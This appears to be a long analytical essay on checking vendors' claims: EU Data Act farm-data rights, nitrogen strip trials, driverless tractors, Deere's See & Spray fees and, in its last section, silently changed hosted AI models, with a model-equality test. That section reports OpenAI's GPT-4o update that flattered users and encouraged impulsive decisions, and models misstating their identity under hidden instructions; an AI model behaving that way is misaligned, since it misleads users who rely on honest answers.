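The Data Act lets the user of a connected machine obtain the data it generates, along with the information needed to interpret them, and tell the vendor to send the data to someone else. An independent agronomist could then receive a farm's records directly from the manufacturer. Before a sale, the seller must explain what data the machine can generate and how the buyer can retrieve them.

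The law covers raw data and data that the vendor has processed just enough to make them usable. It excludes information that the vendor derives through further investment, especially with complex proprietary algorithms, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The distinction will not always be obvious, but yield per acre seems to be covered, since calculating it takes little more than multiplication and division.

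A sprayer that detects weeds is a harder case. The farmer should be able to get its position, speed and spray flow, but the software's classification of a plant as a weed is probably derived information. The farmer might therefore learn where the sprayer sprayed but not why, which would let them check the bill but not whether the spraying was needed.

Autonomy as a service may create a bigger gap. The law defines a user as someone who owns a connected product, has temporary rights to use it, or receives a digital service that makes it work. A farmer who buys or rents the sprayer qualifies. If the vendor keeps the sprayer, runs it and charges per acre sprayed, the farmer may not qualify. On that reading, the vendor would be the user of its own machine, and the farmer would get only the records the contract promised.

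The access rules also generally don't apply to machines and digital services from companies that count as small under EU rules, unless the company belongs to a larger group or works as a subcontractor for one. A farmer who tries a robot from a start-up may therefore have weaker rights than one who buys from a multinational.

Article 4(13) of the law also bars vendors from using a farmer's data to derive insights into the farmer's economic situation, assets or production methods that could undermine the farmer's commercial position. A vendor that knows a farm's yields and fuel bills, for example, could estimate how large a price increase the farm would tolerate. The Next Web's *John Deere launches JD, an AI assistant that answers questions* (2026) pointed out that Deere's ten-point commitment has no equivalent clause. Under the law, farmers in turn may not use the data to study the manufacturer's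 finances or production methods, though checking whether a sprayer works seems to be allowed.

Farmers may find these rights slow to enforce. Germany, for example, gave its Federal Network Agency the job of enforcing the law only on 30 May 2026. Users can take a refusal to a certified dispute body, but it has 90 days to decide, which is longer than the planting season, and its decision is binding only if both sides agreed to that beforehand.

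### Trade secrets

A vendor can also refuse to hand over data that would reveal its trade secrets. As the law stands, the user and the vendor should first try to agree on ways to keep the data confidential. If they can't agree, or if the user breaks the agreement, the vendor may withhold the secret data. It may also refuse a specific request in exceptional circumstances, if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. Either way, it must give the user its reasons in writing and notify the authority.

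In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making refusal easier, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the draft drops the requirement for exceptional circumstances and lowers "highly likely" to "likely". It also adds a ground for refusal, a high risk that the secrets would leak to entities in countries with weaker protection. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reported that a June 2026 draft from the Council, which represents the member states, kept the added ground, while two European Parliament committees prepared opinions against making refusal easier.

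The Council settled its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two must then negotiate, and the 2023 wording applies until they finish.

It is hard to tell how often vendors refuse. Wiesemann (2026) presented a poll of the audience at a German conference on the Data Act. Of those polled, 46% had identified trade secrets in their data, but no more than 3% had already used the power to refuse. The audience was not a typical sample, and its members worked on the data holders' side. The low number of refusals could also mean that few users had asked for data.

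Little is known about farmers' use of the law either. In a German government survey from the winter of 2024–25, more than 85% of farms used at least one digital technology and 36.5% used software to manage fields or herds. The federal government told parliament that it had not investigated whether farmers keep control of their data in practice, and that it had no findings on the contracts farm platforms use. When asked whether farmers could take all their past records to a new provider, it described the legal right but gave no evidence that anyone had done so.

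### Judging advice about nitrogen

Even with complete records, a farmer could not judge some of the advice that vendors sell, such as how much nitrogen fertiliser to put on maize. Maize needs a lot of nitrogen, but the soil supplies some of it, an amount that varies with the soil and the weather. Too little nitrogen lowers the yield, and too much wastes money and pollutes water. Farmers can get a recommended rate from soil tests, sensors that measure light reflected from the leaves, computer models of crop growth or simple formulas.

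The usual standard for such advice is the economically optimal rate, at which one more pound of nitrogen costs as much as the extra grain is worth. With maize at $4 a bushel and nitrogen at 40 cents a pound, a farmer should keep adding nitrogen as long as another pound produces at least a tenth of a bushel.

In *Corn Nitrogen Rate Recommendation Tools' Performance across Eight US Midwest Corn Belt States*, Ransom and colleagues (2020) used this standard to compare 31 publicly available tools. They ran trials at 49 sites over three seasons. At each site they applied eight nitrogen rates, in steps of 45 kilograms a hectare (about 40 pounds an acre), either all at planting or partly at planting and the rest during growth. They estimated the best rate for each site and season from the yields and compared it with each tool's recommendation.

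The tools were poor at predicting how the best rate differed between sites. Only 10 of the 31 gave recommendations that correlated even weakly with the best rate, and the strongest correlation accounted for about a fifth of the variation between sites. On other measures, several methods came fairly close to the best rate, including soil nitrate tests and a regional average of the most profitable rates, but no tool was reliable everywhere.

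The financial results look much better. All the tools except one crop model earned returns similar to those of the best rate. This is less contradictory than it seems, because yield changes slowly around the optimum. In an invented example, suppose the yield from *N* pounds of nitrogen an acre is

100 + 0.7*N* − 0.002*N*² bushels.

At the prices above, the best rate is 150 pounds. Using 30 pounds too much or too little costs about $7 an acre, and a 60-pound error costs about $29. Bad advice may therefore cost a farmer only a little per acre, but a 30-pound error across 1,000 acres would cost $7,200 a year.

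These results are a reason not to assume that the farmer's difficulty comes from lost skill. If researchers' tools cannot predict the best rate for a particular field, most farmers probably never could, though experience may have taught them a rate that worked reasonably well. The comparison is less informative about today's commercial software, because the tools tested were public and the trials ended in 2016.

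### Why the yield map cannot settle it

After the harvest, the farmer's records contain the nitrogen rate and the yield for each part of the field, but not the yield that part would have produced at another rate, because the farmer applied only one rate there.

Comparing different parts of the field can be misleading. Suppose the software recommends 200 pounds of nitrogen an acre for the half with deep soil and 160 for the half with thin soil, and the halves yield 220 and 180 bushels. The farmer can't tell from this how much of the 40-bushel difference came from the extra nitrogen, because the deep soil might have yielded 220 with 160 pounds as well. The better the software matches the rate to the soil, the harder it is to separate the nitrogen's effect from the soil's.

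Last year's harvest is no better as a comparison, because the weather was different. The farmer needs to compare two rates on similar ground in the same season.

### How strip trials answer the question

In a strip trial, the farmer divides a field into long strips and applies the recommended rate to some and another rate to the rest. The order should be random so that neither rate consistently gets the better ground. The combine then records the yield of each strip, and the difference between the average yields at the two rates estimates the effect of changing the rate.

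The Data-Intensive Farm Management project, led from the University of Illinois, runs more detailed trials with the farmer's own machinery (Bullock et al., *The Data-Intensive Farm Management Project*, 2019). The researchers divide a whole field into many small plots and write a prescription file that randomly assigns an input rate to each. The machine changes the rate automatically as it crosses the field, and the combine's yield monitor records the results, so the farmer has almost no extra work.

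Large differences are fairly easy to detect this way, but small ones take a lot of land. For two treatments, the number of strips that each one needs is approximately

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to one trial in twenty when there is no real difference (the 5% level). The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size (80% power). If yields vary between strips with a standard deviation of 12 bushels an acre, a trial needs:

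| Real difference (bushels an acre) | Strips per treatment | Land for both treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 250 | about 900 acres |
| 10 | about 23 | about 84 acres |

The last column assumes strips 60 feet wide and a quarter of a mile long, or about 1.8 acres each.

A gain of 3 bushels an acre would be worth $12 an acre at $4 a bushel, or nearly $11,000 a year on 900 acres, but few farms could detect it in a season. If a vendor charged $8 an acre for advice, its customers would have trouble telling whether the advice added 3 bushels or nothing.

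A farmer can run the trial with fewer strips by putting the two rates side by side and analysing the difference within each pair, because neighbouring strips tend to have similar soil. If three quarters of the variation in yield is common to both strips in a pair, a trial to detect a 3-bushel gain needs about 63 pairs, or 126 strips, compared with about 500 strips in the simple design.

A combine may take a thousand readings along one strip, but they share the same patch of ground and the same rate, so they provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests would. Neighbouring small plots in a whole-field trial also resemble each other, so they are not fully independent either. A single season's trial, however large, shows only what happened in that season's weather.

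Strip trials also require applying a rate that the vendor's software would not recommend. An owner with a variable-rate spreader can load any file, but a farmer who buys the work by the acre needs the vendor to agree to the different rate, and should probably write this into the contract before the season starts.

### Pooled trials

Farmers can share the work of a trial. If 25 farms each contribute ten strips per treatment, together they reach 250, using about 36 acres each. A cooperative, a university or a farmers' association could organise the trial and send every member the same design. In the EU, members with different brands could use the Data Act to have their records sent to the same place. They could not use it to have the data sent to a company that EU law designates as a "gatekeeper", a category for the largest digital platforms.

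The average gain over 25 farms is not enough for any one farmer to decide whether to follow the advice, which might add 6 bushels on clay and nothing on sand. Detecting a difference in gain between two equally large groups takes about four times as many strips as detecting an average gain of the same size, or about 1,000 strips per treatment for a 3-bushel difference. Adding more farms in the same county also will not average out the effects of the weather they share.

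Vendors already have data from many machines. John Deere reserves the right to combine customers' anonymised data, and to analyse data for trends that help with product development, warranty services and fault prediction. A single owner could hardly predict faults from their own data. Suppose a fault affects one combine in 200 each year. Someone who keeps one combine for 17 years has about an 8% chance of seeing it, while a vendor with 10,000 connected combines will see about 50 cases a year and can look for what preceded them.

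A vendor can compare versions of its software in the same way. If it releases an update to a random half of its planters, it can find out within a season whether the update improved seed spacing. The farmers who received the update would see only that this year differed from last year.

For nitrogen, though, even a million acres of ordinary records can mislead, because farmers put more fertiliser on land where they expect more grain. Adding more farms does not remove that pattern, so the vendor would have to vary the rates deliberately. It is far better placed to do this than a farmer, because it can write trial strips into thousands of prescriptions at little expense. A vendor that has never run such a trial does not know what its advice is worth either, so a buyer could reasonably ask whether it has run one and what it found.

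Large pools of data may also protect their holders from competition. Cross (2026), in *John Deere dominates farm machinery. Now it’s moving deeper into farm data*, asked whether Deere's expansion into data and AI would increase its dominance. A newcomer with data from a few hundred fields cannot match what a large vendor learns from its customers unless those customers transfer their records to the newcomer. The German government told parliament it had no indication that any one supplier dominated the German market for farm technology.

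### What farmers learn from the tools

Precision tools can add to a farmer's knowledge. Lundström and Lindblom (2018), in *Considering Farmers' Situated Knowledge of Using Agricultural Decision Support Systems*, studied Swedish farmers who used CropSAT, which turns satellite images into nitrogen prescriptions. They found that CropSAT supported decisions and helped people learn from one another, as farmers combined the images with what they already knew about their fields. This small case study did not test whether the farmers' decisions improved, but its account is plausible because CropSAT left decisions to the farmer, who had a reason to think about why one corner of a field looked pale.

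The evidence on dependence includes a case that did not involve software. In *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal*, Stone (2007) followed cotton growers in an Indian district over several years. Seeds went in and out of fashion from village to village with little agronomic reason. Growers were copying each other, and the process of trying seeds and learning from the results had broken down. Stone did not blame genetic modification itself, and noted that it had encouraged experimentation in the state of Gujarat.

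When products change faster than people can test them, experience stops accumulating, and this could happen with farm software. A farmer who needs three seasons of strip trials to judge a recommendation tool learns little if the vendor replaces the tool every winter. The farmer would still have access and practice, but could not say whether this year's version was any good.

In 2026 Deere introduced JD, an AI assistant in Operations Center that answers questions about a farm's own records. The Next Web's examples include comparing fuel use across years and finding which sprayer operator covers the most acres an hour. The assistant lowers the skill needed to interpret records, because a farmer who never learned to use the dashboards can now ask a question instead.

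The company that made the machine and stores its data also interprets that data. A farmer who asks the assistant whether the new planter is better than the old one is therefore asking the seller. Even an accurate answer can mislead if the question was poor. For example, the operator who covers the most acres an hour may be driving too fast to spray well. The farmer can check the assistant's arithmetic by exporting the data for a few fields and doing the sums in a spreadsheet, but would have to look at the fields to see whether the fast operator left more weeds.

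## Driverless tractors and sprayers sold by subscription or by the acre

Farmers can now buy driverless tillage, and sprayers that use cameras to identify weeds. In most of these deals, the farmer still owns the machine and pays the vendor for the software, cameras and connection that let it work by itself. This leaves the farmer with more to do than if they hired a company to do the whole job.

### What farmers can buy in late 2026

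Deere opened orders for autonomous tillage in November 2025 in every US state except Alaska, Hawaii and California, according to *What We've Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage* (Kramer, 2026), an interview with a product manager at the Deere dealer RDO. California requires an operator in farm vehicles. The kit puts 16 cameras on the roof of a recent large Deere tractor, which must pull a Deere tillage tool. Deere first charged about $4 an acre, then in 2026 switched to a flat fee for unlimited acres. In AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying*, Deere's Michael Porter put the cost at $40,000 to $50,000 for customers who cover 5,000 to 7,000 acres a year, or roughly $6 to $10 an acre if the whole cost falls in one year.

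OutRun, from AGCO's brand PTx Trimble, is a kit that farmers can move from one tractor to another. It does tillage, and at harvest it drives the cart that carries grain away from the combine. Manitoba Co-operator's *Agco autonomous farm equipment rig ready for limited release* (2025) reported a price of $50,000 to $60,000 for the hardware plus $15,000 a year. AGCO had also planned to charge by use but dropped the plan. AGCO added night work on 1 December, according to its *PTx Trimble OutRun Autonomy Now Runs at Night* (2026).

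A third company, Sabanto, also sells retrofit kits. High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026) reported that the kits now support planters fitted with Precision Planting's 20|20 monitoring and control system.

Under a flat fee, the farmer bears the risk of downtime, because the fee is due even when the machine isn't working, whereas a per-acre fee is charged only for acres worked. If OutRun's hardware lasts five years, the system costs about $5 an acre on 5,000 acres a year and $26 an acre on 1,000. Downtime is still common. RDO's customers ran seven Deere tractors over roughly 70 days in autumn 2025, and on more than half of those days the tractors did less than five hours of autonomous work.

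Some companies have sold the work itself, which the trade calls farming as a service. Around 2022, Precision Farming Dealer reported that the Australian company SwarmFarm leased out driverless sprayers for about $60,000 a year, including a technician, and that Sabanto planted fields with its own fleet. Students at Ohio State University proposed a price per acre that the farmer would pay if 98% of the seeds came up, known as a 98% stand.

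A farmer can check a stand by counting how many seed positions have a plant. About 230 positions would usually be enough to tell a 98% stand from a 95% one, if seeds fail independently of one another. But cold soil and poor seed also lower the stand, so the farmer and the provider could still disagree about who was to blame for a bad one.

### Setting up the job and watching it

Before Deere's tractor can till a field, someone has to drive around the edge to record the boundary. The farmer then adjusts the tillage tool, sets up the turns in the cab, picks a starting point and climbs out. Once the farmer is about 150 feet away, an option to start the job appears on their phone.

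The tractor stops for several reasons, and different people deal with them:

- If dust blocks the cameras, the tractor waits and restarts by itself.
- If it meets an object that it can't pass, it sends five pictures to Deere's subsidiary Blue River, whose staff decide whether it can drive around.
- If it meets a person or a vehicle, the farmer has to come back to the field.

Carbon Robotics, which sells a rival kit, also has a remote team to handle stoppages, according to Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit*.

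These remote workers judge obstacles, but the farmer has to judge whether the tool is running at the right depth or dragging a ball of old stalks. Deere's cameras do cover the tool, and *Deere Offers New Autonomous Upgrades* (Miller, 2025) quotes Porter saying that farmers can watch from home. But as Kramer pointed out, a farmer who stares at a phone all day may as well sit in the tractor. One of RDO's customers went to his daughter's volleyball game and checked the tractor now and then. It was still running when he got home, so he could tell that it hadn't hit anything, but he could tell very little about the soil from that.

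### Purdue's estimate of the costs

Autonomy is generally not yet cost-competitive on commercial grain farms, as Fiechter and Strine (2026), in *Are Autonomous Farm Machines Economically Ready Yet?*, concluded from a model of a Midwestern maize and soybean farm. They compared a farm where people drive every machine with one where no machine has a driver. In a podcast, Purdue University's *When Will Autonomous Farm Equipment Actually Pay?* (2026), they gave their assumptions for current technology:

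- a driverless machine works at 80% of a human driver's efficiency, for up to 18 hours a day;
- it needs six minutes of human attention for every hour it runs;
- the hardware costs about $40,000 per tractor, and the vendor charges about $3 an acre for each pass over the field;
- hired labour costs $30 an hour.

On these figures, the driverless farm earned about $25 less per acre. Wages would have to exceed $140 an hour for it to earn more. If the machines matched human drivers and needed minimal supervision and fees, that threshold would fall to $45, which Fiechter thought some farms might be approaching once they count all the costs of an employee.

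A real labour shortage makes the machines profitable much faster, because a farm that can't hire anyone at all would otherwise have to leave land idle. Lower fees and better efficiency would help too. The model also assumed that farms automate everything or nothing, whereas Deere is selling autonomy for tillage, probably one of the easiest jobs to automate. A farm that automates only tillage could do better than the model predicts.

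The six minutes cover keeping track of the machine. Suppose the farmer spends another six minutes per machine hour digging in the soil to check the work. At $30 an hour, that time costs $3 per machine hour, or 15 cents an acre for a tractor that tills 20 acres an hour. Even if travel tripled that cost, it would be small beside the $25 shortfall. So for tillage, the weak claim that delegation makes judging more expensive may be true but not matter very much.

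### Monarch Tractor

Starting in early 2024, Burks Tractor, a dealership in Idaho, bought ten electric tractors from the Californian start-up Monarch for nearly $800,000. It later sued Monarch for breach of contract and warranty. According to the trade magazine Farm Equipment, Burks alleged that Monarch had described the tractors as "fully autonomous and not limited by location or time", but that they could not operate autonomously. Burks also alleged that Monarch tried to fix them, eventually admitted the limitations and refused to take the tractors back.

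If the claims are true, noticing the failure took no special skill, because anyone can see whether a tractor drives itself across a field. Judging the tractors before buying them was harder, even for a tractor dealer. Monarch's announcements might have helped, but they came late. In July 2024, months after Burks started buying, the company said that $133 million of new investment would support "the development of Autodrive", its autonomous driving feature. It began rolling out Autodrive in 2025, for pushing feed on dairy farms.

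A trial on the buyer's own land, before payment, would have been a better test than any brochure. A demonstration the seller controls is less useful, though buyers can still learn from it when something goes wrong. At one dealer's field day for a different driverless system, a swarm of gnats stopped the tractor. A farmer watching said he was glad to see it, because he would expect the same on his own farm.

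Burks also needed someone to hold responsible. In November 2025 Monarch warned 102 employees of layoffs. It later laid off nearly all its staff, left its headquarters in 2026 and announced that a large equipment manufacturer had acquired its core technology, as Precision Farming Dealer reported. US state laws generally require a manufacturer to buy back qualifying unsold machines when a dealer relationship ends. Several Monarch dealers invoked these laws in court, according to a dealers' association writing in Farm Equipment, but dealers can recover little from a company that has no money.

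If a vendor failed, farmers who pay by subscription would also lose the autonomy they paid for, though their tractors would probably still run with a driver. OutRun's annual fee covers cloud computing and a satellite connection, and Deere's tractors rely on Blue River's staff to get past some obstacles. Holding back part of the price until the machine has finished a season would partly protect the buyer against a machine that never works, but not against a vendor that closes in year three.

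### A fee for the acres a sprayer skips

See & Spray is Deere's system for spraying weeds individually. Cameras on the boom photograph the ground, and software estimates the probability that each pixel is part of a weed. The nearest nozzles open when that probability exceeds a threshold, which the operator sets by choosing one of five sensitivity settings. In the 2022 version, the threshold was 0.4 at the highest sensitivity and 0.9 at the lowest.

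John Deere's *Getting Started with See & Spray™ Premium* lists a fee of $5 for each crop acre that the sprayer covers but does not spray, and $1 on fallow land. An unlimited licence costs $28,000 a year. The licence is cheaper above 5,600 unsprayed crop acres, or about 10,400 crop acres in total if the sprayer treats 46% of the ground.

Deere earns more from this fee when its system finds fewer weeds, which would not be true of a charge for each acre sprayed. If the sprayer never sprayed at all, Deere would collect the full $5 an acre and the system would report a 100% saving. The farmer would notice that within weeks, but might not notice if the sprayer missed one small weed in ten. Nothing suggests that Deere has tuned the software to miss weeds, and the farmer can raise the sensitivity, but Deere decides what each setting means and can change it in an update. The unlimited licence removes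 this incentive because Deere earns the same however much the machine sprays.

In a press release from John Deere (2025), a marketing manager said, "If See & Spray doesn't save you money, you don't pay." But Deere defines "savings" as a reduction in spray volume, not in money spent. *Opportunity Costs to Consider when Adopting See & Spray™ Technology*, by Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, uses Deere's records from about 16,000 fields to compare a new $750,000 See & Spray Premium with an ordinary $650,000 sprayer. In row crops, the more expensive machine paid off only if the herbicide cost about $11 an acre or more. With an $8 herbicide, an average soybean grower would lose $1.46 an acre and still owe the fee.

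### Checking the reported saving

Deere's own system measures the area that the fee is based on. The 2024 licence (John Deere, 2023), which used an older fee, let customers see their usage in Operations Center and gave them 30 days to ask for a review if they doubted the figure. It also required the sprayer to connect to Deere's platform at least every three days and allowed Deere to switch the software off remotely when the licence ran out.

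In 2025, Todd Frey, a custom operator in Ontario, tried Deere's See & Spray on his own 125-acre maize field. Sprayers101 published the results in *Green-on-Green in Ontario*. The sprayer treated 25.8% of the field. At Frey's commercial rates, the job would have cost 3,508 Canadian dollars, including Deere's fee, compared with 4,139 for spraying the whole field. Leaving about three quarters of the field unsprayed would have cut the bill by only 15%, partly because Frey used a stronger dose of one herbicide.

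The Deere report for this field, Sprayers101's *Desboration Acres See and Spray Map June 18 2025* (2025), gives a larger saving than its own gallon figures support, so the subtraction is worth doing. It lists 496 gallons applied, compared with 1,652 for the whole field at the target rate, a difference of 1,156 gallons, or 70%. The report gives the saving as 1,225 gallons, or 74.2%. It seems that this figure is the unsprayed area multiplied by the target rate of about 13 gallons an acre, which leaves out the higher rate of about 15 gallons on each acre the sprayer treated. The fee is unaffected because it depends on area.

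A farmer can check the 496 gallons independently by filling the tank to a mark before the job and measuring what it takes to refill it. The tank can't show whether the skipped ground had weeds on it. For that the farmer needs to compare strips:

- An unsprayed strip shows how many weeds would have grown without any treatment.
- A fully sprayed strip next to it shows what the herbicide can do when it reaches every plant.
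- If the targeted area has clearly more surviving weeds than the fully sprayed strip, the cameras probably missed some.

Small differences need many strips, as with fertiliser trials, and the farmer should pull the weeds in the unsprayed strip before they set seed.

Researchers use a quicker method. They put blue dye in the tank, and any weed without dye just after the sprayer passes is a miss. If a farmer examines 100 weeds and finds 10 without dye, the true miss rate is probably between 5% and 18%. The check takes an hour or so and requires no knowledge of software. The sample has to include small weeds, because the cameras tend to miss them.

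### What the field trials found

*Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used dye on 7,971 marked weeds in maize, cotton and soybean fields in five states. A typical small pigweed had a 98% chance of being sprayed at the highest sensitivity and a 48% chance at the lowest. For morningglories, which were easier, the chances were 99.6% and 84.4%. Three of the twelve authors worked for Blue River, but the poor results at the lowest setting suggest the paper was not written to promote the sprayer. The trial used 2022 software, so the current figures may be better.

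The weeds a sprayer misses add up over time. *Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) describes an Arkansas trial in which the same soybean plots got the same treatment for three years. Spraying everything after the crop came up cost about $92 an acre, and targeted spraying saved $17 to $52 of that on average. Weed numbers did not rise in the fully sprayed plots or at the sprayer's highest sensitivity setting, but at the lowest setting they rose from 867 per hectare in the first year to 11,300 in the third.

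A farmer who chose a setting by the first year's saving could easily have picked the wrong one. In the early spraying, the lowest sensitivity treated 41% of the ground and the highest 58%. At today's prices, Deere would earn about $2.94 an acre at the lowest setting and $2.11 at the highest. The farmer's report would also show a bigger saving at the lowest setting, but nothing in it would predict the weeds two years later. The evidence is in the field, where at harvest the lowest setting had left an average of 1,380 Palmer amaranth plants per hectare that could still set seed, compared with 268 after full spraying.

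Savings also depend on how else the farmer controls weeds. Science Societies' *Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* describes Nebraska trials in which targeted spraying of maize saved 94% of the herbicide in one application and 87% in the next. The following year the researchers did not use a residual herbicide, the kind that stays in the soil and stops weeds from emerging, and the saving was at most 5%. A vendor's average, such as the nearly 50% that Deere reported for 2025, is therefore a poor guide to the savings on a particular field.

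Deere also advertises higher yields. Trials it commissioned in seven states found an average gain of 2 bushels of soybeans an acre, which Deere attributes to less herbicide injury to the crop. *Soybean Targeted Spray Technology Study* (2025), by the seed company Beck's, found similar yields with both methods. Few farms are large enough to detect a 2-bushel difference with their own test strips.

### What an absent driver misses

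A driver can notice slipping wheels, failing bearings and stalks piling up in front of the tool. Cameras can record the stalks, but this helps only if someone looks at the images or software recognises the problem. Deere's tractor stops when it detects standing water, but that is different from noticing that the soil is slightly too wet to till. A driver may well be better at noticing faults that no sensor was designed to detect.

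Sensors can detect things that drivers can't see. In 2024 Deere was piloting FurrowVision, a sensor that records the slot where the planter drops its seed, which isn't visible from the cab, according to AgWeb's *John Deere Details Precision Upgrades For 2024*. In Frey's field, the cameras found weeds under old crop residue, in places that looked like clean ground to a person.

A sprayer's weed map shows only the weeds its software recognised. If the software mistakes a pigweed for a soybean plant, the sprayer neither sprays nor records it, so the error makes the field look cleaner on the map. Koenig Equipment, a Deere dealer, tells customers they can track the quality of the job in Deere's app and display, which can reveal a blocked nozzle or the wrong speed. But to find missed weeds, the farmer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same cameras, such as dye or a walk through the rows.

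The driver whom a driverless tractor replaces is often not the owner. RDO's staff said that tillage drivers in the upper Midwest are sometimes retired farmers or teachers. A farm that replaces one of them loses someone who might have reported a problem, but the owner's skill doesn't change. Owners who did the driving themselves still get some practice, because they adjust the tools and till the awkward corners that the machine can't handle.

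*Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Quint Pottinger, a farmer in Kentucky, planted all his row crops, about 2,000 acres, with a driverless tractor in spring 2026. He checked the cameras at 6 a.m., and the tractor planted until around midnight. He ran the system himself rather than hiring a company, and a person still drove the combine at harvest.

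The field trials measured weeds, herbicide and yields, and Purdue modelled profits, but none of this work tested whether farmers became better or worse at judging fieldwork after they stopped driving. Deere began general sales of autonomous tillage only in November 2025, so most of its customers stopped driving too recently for such a test to show much.

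## Hosted AI models that change without the customer's knowledge

A company that uses AI to sort its customers' emails usually has no copy of the model. It sends each email to a vendor's computers, which run the model and send text back. The vendor can change this hosted model between one email and the next, and the customer may not notice because it doesn't have to download or restart anything.

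The customer sees the text, the name of the model and a bill. Vendors usually charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Much of what determines the quality of the text stays out of sight:

- Weights: the billions of numbers that the model learned in training.
- Compression: rounding the weights to fewer digits makes a model cheaper to run, and may make it slightly worse.
- Routing: the vendor's software chooses which server answers a request, and sometimes which model.
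- System instructions: the vendor can add text to every request, for example to make the answers shorter.
- Reasoning tokens: many models write out their working before they answer. The customer pays for this text but typically gets only a summary of it.

Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several models about their size and compression, and got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. The models were better at naming their developer, but they often got it wrong when a hidden instruction told them to pose as Meta's Llama model.

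### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a measure. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main measure, which had limited flattery.

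Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it went ahead despite the testers' doubts. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring usage and user feedback, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

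Within about five days, users had the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and an old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

A company that rated an AI adviser by how much its staff liked the answers could have recorded this update as an improvement. The company would have had records, access and a means to act, but a poor standard for judging the adviser's work.

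### Anthropic's three faults

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones at first, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

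| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Out-of-place tokens appeared, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | 4 to 12 September |

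The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud service, and almost none made through Google's.

A small share of bad answers is very hard to detect from averages. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of a customer's tasks, and misrouted requests fail 30% of the time. If 16% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 13.2%. By the same kind of calculation as for strip trials, the customer would need about 1,600 tasks before the change and 1,600 after it to detect the rise reliably. If only 0.8% are misrouted, the customer would need more than half a million tasks both before and after.

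Anthropic's routing was "sticky", though, so if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. In the same example, a customer who always got the wrong server would need only about 60 tasks before the change and 60 after to detect it. This helps explain why some users were sure the model had deteriorated while others saw nothing unusual.

Anthropic's own tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the faults barely affected its scores. The company said it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared, and each fault had different symptoms on different hardware.

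Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. It gave a detailed account and admitted serious mistakes, which makes the denial more credible, but a customer looking at the answers in August could not have told whether a fault or deliberate cost-cutting had made them worse.

### Testing whether two models are the same

If a developer has published a model's weights, a customer can compare a vendor's version with the original. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs nothing but text:

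1. Choose some prompts. Their main test used 25 random snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, and asked the model to continue each one.
2. Collect an average of ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the vendor, or 250 from each.
3. Take two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. Do this for every such pair.
4. Average the counts for pairs within the trusted group (*A*), pairs within the vendor's group (*B*), and pairs with one answer from each (*C*). The test statistic is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.
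5. Shuffle all 500 answers into two random groups and calculate the statistic again. Repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the real one, conclude that the models differ.

A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so the test must account for how much they vary when the model hasn't changed. The test statistic is the average number of matching positions between two trusted answers, plus the average between two vendor answers, minus twice the average between a trusted answer and a vendor answer. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average. If the vendor runs the same model, the other two averages should also be about 12, so the statistic should be about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the vendor's answers match one another at 14 positions but match the trusted ones at only 10, the statistic is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6.

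With ten answers per prompt, the test detected several kinds of compression and a hidden watermark at a median rate of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services from nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They compared characters instead of tokens and accepted either of two common levels of numerical precision. Eleven of the 31 services differed from the model Meta had published. The false-alarm rate was set at 1%, so the expected number of false alarms among the 31 was less than one. Each test cost less than $1.

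A different model is not necessarily worse. On a set of programming tasks, the size of the statistic explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two services. But some services differed from the original about as much as an entirely different model would. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that none of the companies saw the results before publication.

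### Substituting a cheaper model for some requests

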